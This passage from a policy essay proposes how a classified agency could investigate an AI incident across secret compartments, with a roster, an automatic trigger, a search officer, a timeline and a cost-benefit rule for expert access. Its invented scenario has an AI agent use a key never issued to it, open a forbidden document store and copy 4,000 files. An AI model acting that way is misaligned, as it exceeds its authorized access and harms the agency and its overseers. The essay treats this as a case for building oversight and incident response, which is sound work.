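| Hastings-Woodhouse | Nearly everything a contractor can see | A small civilian board | At checkpoints, and within hours of an emergency pause |
| METR | Transcripts, models, staff accounts, patterns in training data | Independent investigators, then the public in part | First findings early, the rest in weeks or months |
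| Amodei | Safety practices, risk controls, serious incidents | Embedded assessors, regulators | Continuously, and after incidents |
| White House Accord | Whether internal controls work | Hired auditors | At audits |

### What to arrange beforehand

Kokotajlo's and Amodei's proposals would help people notice faults before an accident, and METR's would help explain one afterward. None of the five describes how an investigator could follow a cause from one compartment into another during the first three days. A classified program could do this with four arrangements, which the head of the agency would approve in a standing order:

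- **A roster.** About a dozen specialists outside the program keep their clearances current, take part in a yearly exercise and agree to travel at short notice. They learn none of the program's secrets until someone calls them in.
- **A trigger.** Certain events start the response automatically, such as an agent using a password that nobody issued to it. A duty officer outside the program receives the alert. The program's managers can object in writing but can't cancel it.
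- **A search officer.** One person keeps a complete list of compartments and models and may search all of them to answer an investigator's question. A second official watches every search.
- **A warning form.** Security staff agree in advance on what a short warning may contain, so that nobody has to negotiate each sentence during the emergency.

The standing order is necessary because many incidents would not meet the legal test for emergency disclosure. Everyone in the plan therefore already has a clearance and only needs to be read in.

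### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to sort reports on a closed network. One night the agent finds another system's key in a configuration file, uses it to open a document store it wasn't authorized to access, and copies 4,000 files to a shared server. Fourteen other systems at the agency run on the same model. The programmers who run the agent don't know that a separate compartment supplied some of the model's training data from secret exercises in breaking into foreign networks.

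The alert reaches the duty officer within minutes. After half an hour, the officer has not been able to show that the alert is false, so the agent has to be paused. The program manager objects that the agent was only being thorough. The duty officer records the objection and keeps the agent paused. The logs go into storage that neither the agent nor the program's staff can alter. The altered transcripts at OpenAI justify this precaution.

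Four hours in, nobody knows the cause, but the other operators don't need it yet. The safety chief, an official who answers to the agency head and not to the program, sends them this warning:

> Agents running this model may use keys and passwords that nobody issued to them. Remove stored credentials from any place your agents can read, and search your logs from March 1 onward for any system using another system's key. Reply by 18:00 with what you find.

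The text doesn't name the program or describe the files. The owners of the document store get a separate notice, so they can check what the agent copied.

Two experts from the roster arrive at hour six. They list the facts before discussing explanations. The agent's instructions included the phrase "use all available resources", which might explain what it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating AI misbehavior, warns that a bad action alone does not show bad motives, and that researchers have mostly found innocent explanations for such cases. The experts therefore rerun the task 200 times on an isolated machine with a spare key left in a folder. The agent takes the key in 60 runs. When they delete the phrase, it still takes the key in 54 runs, so the phrase is not the main cause.

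They then try a version of the model saved two months earlier, and it never takes the key in 200 runs. Its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, but the difference between the two versions is far too large to be chance. Something in the later training probably changed the behavior.

At hour 24 the experts ask the search officer whether any data added in those two months showed an agent succeeding with credentials it had not been given. The officer runs a classifier over the training data in every compartment and answers that there are about 1,900 such examples, in a compartment the experts can't enter. Even this answer reveals that the compartment exists, but it saves the experts from spending weeks on the wrong records.

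The leader of the data compartment refuses to open the full set of 1,900 examples, because they show how the agency breaks into foreign networks. This is a serious objection, and the plan gives the leader six hours to make it. The agency head decides that one expert may read 50 examples in a guarded room. The search officer picks the 50 at random, and the leader can swap up to five but must record why. The compartment's staff then write imitations with invented targets, and the first expert checks them against the originals. The second expert can work with the imitations without learning the methods.

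Engineers inside the data compartment also train two small copies of the model, one with the 1,900 examples and one without. The first takes the key in 22 percent of runs and the second in 1 percent. A small copy may not behave like the full model, so the report at hour 72 calls the examples only the probable cause and recommends removing them before the agent resumes work.

| Hour | Who is told | What they see | Who authorizes it | What goes on record |
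|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Duty officer | The alert and a list of systems the agent can reach | Automatic | Alert, time, locked copy of the logs |
| 0.5 | Program manager, safety chief | The alert and the reason for the pause | Duty officer | Pause, exact model version, manager's objection |
| 4 | Operators of the 14 other systems, owners of the files | The warning or notice | Safety chief | Text, recipients, replies |
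| 6 | Two roster experts | Transcripts, instructions, tools, and the model on an isolated machine | Safety chief, under the standing order | Each file opened, each test and its result |
| 24 | Search officer | The experts' question and the training data | Standing order, with a second official watching | Question, search method, exact answer |
| 30–36 | Data compartment's leader, then one expert | The request; for the expert, 50 examples | Agency head | Objection, decision, examples read, swaps |
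| 72 | Agency head and inspector general; operators | Full report; for operators, the fault and its repair | Safety chief for the report, agency head for any restart | Findings, guesses marked as guesses, disagreements, unread records |

### When to admit an expert

The agency head needs some way to decide how much an expert may see. The plan should admit an expert when the harm that faster diagnosis is expected to prevent exceeds the added risk of a leak multiplied by its cost. For small risks, this means

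*r* × *d* × *H* > *q* × *L*,

where *r* is the daily chance of a repeat while the cause is unknown, *d* is the number of days the expert is likely to save, *H* is the harm from a repeat, *q* is the added chance that the expert leaks the secret, and *L* is the cost of that leak.

The invented incident gives opposite answers for the incident file and the full training data, even if the expert and the leak risk are the same:

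| | Incident file, hour 6 | All 1,900 examples, hour 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily chance of a repeat (*r*) | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Days saved (*d*) | 20 | 4 |
| Harm from a repeat (*H*) | $50 million | $50 million |
| **Expected harm avoided** | **$5 million** | **$200,000** |
| Added chance of a leak (*q*) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Cost of a leak (*L*) | $100 million | $2 billion |
| **Expected cost of a leak** | **$200,000** | **$4 million** |
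| Decision | Admit | Refuse |

By hour 30 the operators have acted on the warning and the experts have narrowed the search, so further access prevents less harm. A leak would also do much more damage, because foreign targets could close the weaknesses that the agency exploits.

Reading only the 50 examples, by contrast, has an expected cost of about $105,000 if the cost of a leak is proportional to the number of examples. That is less than the $200,000 it would save if the sample is as useful to the expert as the whole set. But if a single example reveals the agency's best method, the cost is not proportional and the leader is right to replace that example.

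The answer for the full data depends heavily on the size of the possible harm. If a repeat could do $1 billion in damage, the two sides would be equal at $4 million. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic with a similar damage threshold. The bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

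All these numbers are guesses, and the people who supply them have a stake in the decision. The compartment's leader knows most about the damage a leak would do and will probably exaggerate it. The leader may also underestimate the harm from a repeat of the incident, which would fall on someone else. The safety chief should therefore estimate the harm from a repeat, and the leader should estimate the damage from a leak, each in writing before seeing the other's figure. If halving or doubling either figure would change the decision, the agency head should look for a smaller disclosure, such as the sample, before choosing between full access and none.

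### Where the plan can fail

A manager might never declare an incident. The automatic trigger makes this harder, but the manager may still control which runs the monitoring covers and can claim afterward that the agent's behavior was within limits. To guard against a false claim, the duty officer should hold a copy of the agent's limits dated before each run. To find gaps in the monitoring, the safety chief can stage a harmless violation without telling the manager and see whether an alert arrives. The State Department similarly tests CRITIC with regular exercises that aim to deliver a simulated message in under ten minutes.

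Staff may notice problems that the monitoring misses but be afraid to report them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel in which a surrogate argues the case so that the employee can stay anonymous and, if possible, a panel outside the employee's chain of command decides it. In a compartment of six people, though, the manager may guess at once who complained.

False alarms are a less dramatic problem. Three a week, each with a one-hour pause, would stop an agent for about 156 hours a year, or less than 2 percent of the time. The agency can tolerate that, but a duty officer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may dismiss the next alarm too quickly.

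The search officer creates a new danger, because a spy in that job could search every compartment. The second official and the search log reduce the risk, but two people working together could defeat both. An agency that finds this risk unacceptable could appoint a searcher in each compartment and have them all answer the same question. This would be slower, and a compartment's leader could pressure a searcher they supervise to report no match.

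A search can also miss a compartment that is not on the list. The search officer would then truthfully report no match, and the experts would wrongly rule out the training data. Comparing the list with records of computing use would reveal most large unlisted projects, but not a small data set prepared on an ordinary workstation.

Finally, the agency head can cancel the standing order, perhaps during the incident that most embarrasses the agency. An act of Congress, like the one Hastings-Woodhouse wants for her board, would make that harder. But if most members of Congress don't know that a program exists, only the few who do could notice that it was violating the law.
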